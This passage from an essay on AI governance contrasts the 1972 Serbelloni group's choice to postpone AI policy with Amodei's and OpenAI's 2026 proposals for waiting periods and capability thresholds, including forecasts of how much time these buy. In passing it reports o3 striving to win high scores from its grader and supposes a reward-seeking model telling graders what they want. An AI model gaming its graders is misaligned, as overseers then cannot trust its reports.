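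The group had put the subject off without naming a date or event that would prompt it to meet again, and "significant degree" was too vague to serve as a condition. This made the decision to wait much harder to defend.

### McCarthy's argument for waiting

McCarthy had set out his reasons in his letter to Michie that April. They fit together as follows.

1. Nobody knows how long it will take to match human intelligence. Fundamental discoveries are missing, so it may take five hundred years or only five.
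2. When people understand intelligence well enough to produce it, they will know much more about the consequences of different policies.
3. Once they have an intelligent machine, they can ask it what those consequences would be.
4. Policy can therefore wait, and the conference might "just waste each other's time".

This objection had considerable merit, given how limited the programs of the day were. In his *Nature* article, Michie described a blind robot whose world has only two places, "here" and "there". The robot can pick something up, let go, or move. It has to get a red object to "there", given that everything "here" is red. A programmer writes the laws of this world as statements of logic, such as that nothing can be in both places at once. The program then deduces a plan to let go, go "here", pick something up and go "there". The programmer must also spell out everything that each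 action leaves unchanged, and Michie admitted that this made automatic deduction unmanageable even for a toy problem.

A safety law written in 1972 might sensibly have required the makers of such programs to publish the statements their robots relied on, so that an inspector could read them. Researchers later largely abandoned these programs for neural networks, which contain no such statements. The law would then have been useless, or harmful if a court had accepted compliance as proof of safety. Technical change still makes AI rules outdated, on a smaller scale. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it came into force in 2024.

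Forecasting side effects is harder still. The psychologist Richard Gregory, whose paper the Serbelloni group read, gave the example of the horse-drawn bus. Buses let builders put up poor housing in valleys that were difficult to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. A committee on the future of the bus would probably have discussed traffic and missed the effect on health.

But some of the Serbelloni ideas did not depend on how programs worked. Auditors can test neural networks as well as logic programs, and governments can agree to restrain competition in either. Michie was already recommending audits of computer programs in November 1972. It was too early to write technical rules, but not to work out who would inspect these systems and what countries would do if they started racing to build them.

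### Whether understanding would come in time

Waiting makes sense only if people will understand the problem before it becomes dangerous, and early enough to act on what they learn. Wiener had already warned that people might correct a fast machine too late, and legislation can also come too late.

McCarthy's uncertainty about the date isn't by itself a reason to wait. Suppose it takes ten years to design good safeguards and get them into law. If people wait for a clear sign of danger, they will finish five years early if it appears fifteen years ahead but eight years late if it appears two years ahead, whether the machine arrives in 1980 or in 2030. So the length of the warning matters more than how far off the machine is. McCarthy had reason to expect a short warning, because he thought the discovery might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, which nobody can predict. He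 also thought that a machine equal to a person would become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computers. That would leave a few years at most between the first machine worth consulting and one far more intelligent than its users.

McCarthy's claim that the builders would understand what they built assumed that they would understand intelligence before programming it, but the developers of trained models did not. He was still partly right that it was too early to plan. Researchers could not measure how far o3 would go to get a high score from its grader until o3 existed, and five more days of discussion on Lake Como would not have revealed what they found. Developers today know a great deal about how models misbehave because they have watched them do it. That knowledge mostly lets them identify problems they cannot yet fix, and they gained it after the models were already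 in wide use.

The idea of asking the machine is circular. A machine that can give reliable advice on governing very intelligent machines is itself one of them, so people have to decide how far to trust it before they can take its advice. They can avoid this problem when they can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. They cannot check a forecast of what a law will do over thirty years, and a reward-seeking model might give whatever forecast its graders would like. A weaker model that people have tested thoroughly could still help them examine a stronger one. AI companies now plan to use AI to speed up safety research, which is a modern form of McCarthy's suggestion. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls these plans "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

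Biologists found a middle course at about the same time. In 1974 Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on containment rules under which most of the work could resume. Regulators later relaxed the rules as the danger came to look smaller. Berg's group acted before any accident but after the experiments had become possible, so it knew what it was regulating. Its task was also easier than slowing AI down would be now, because few laboratories could do the work and little money depended on it.

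For several decades the Serbelloni group's decision did no visible harm. No machine of 1980 or 2000 could have taken control of anything, and a standing committee would have had little to inspect. But the case for waiting weakened as machines improved, and someone had to recognize when waiting was no longer justified.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were saying that understanding had fallen behind. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He published a sequel on 30 November, the same day that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issued a proposal from OpenAI.

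In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to pace the frontier. The speed limit, the most novel of the five, would require a company that had trained a significantly better model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

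Anthropic has started alone, on a smaller scale. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better from theft and improve their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than a hundred of the company's technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

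In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable machines become compared with people. AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". McCarthy had assumed that people would have the understanding they needed by the time such a machine existed.

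OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next two words of a passage probabilities of one in two and one in eight. The geometric mean of these is one in four, so its perplexity is 4. A model that was always certain and always right would score 1. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether people can still monitor what a model does, which is what OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on. In some respects the proposal is not much more definite than "any significant degree". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that it doesn't give the first limit, or say who would check that companies respected it and what would happen to one that didn't.

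### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's measures into its mathematical model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the six-week delay in training pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so when training begins in January, Anthropic will have another six weeks of improvements to use.

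The waiting periods do more, as long as companies apply them to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
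|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A rough calculation shows where such figures come from. Suppose that each new model lets researchers work one and a half times as fast as the last. If they have to wait 60 days for a new model, the work they do in that time would have taken 40 days with it, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations of models, they lose 120 days. With waits of 14 days, they would lose about 28 days in all.

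These are medians from very wide distributions, and both sets of figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But a 60-day wait would gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September only if the figures were wrong by a factor of three or more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared that first essay to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the sequel, he raised the slower speed to 85.

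Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may lose much of its lead through the delay, while everybody else gains little time. The delay may still achieve its narrower aim, because six weeks is enough to fix some security weaknesses in one company's models.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If he is right about the speeds, a four-month delay would end before most legislatures had finished their hearings.

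Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. It thinks no American company or law could provide that alone, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In 1972, when hardly anyone was competing, the Serbelloni group had already listed "international cut-throat competition" among the risks.
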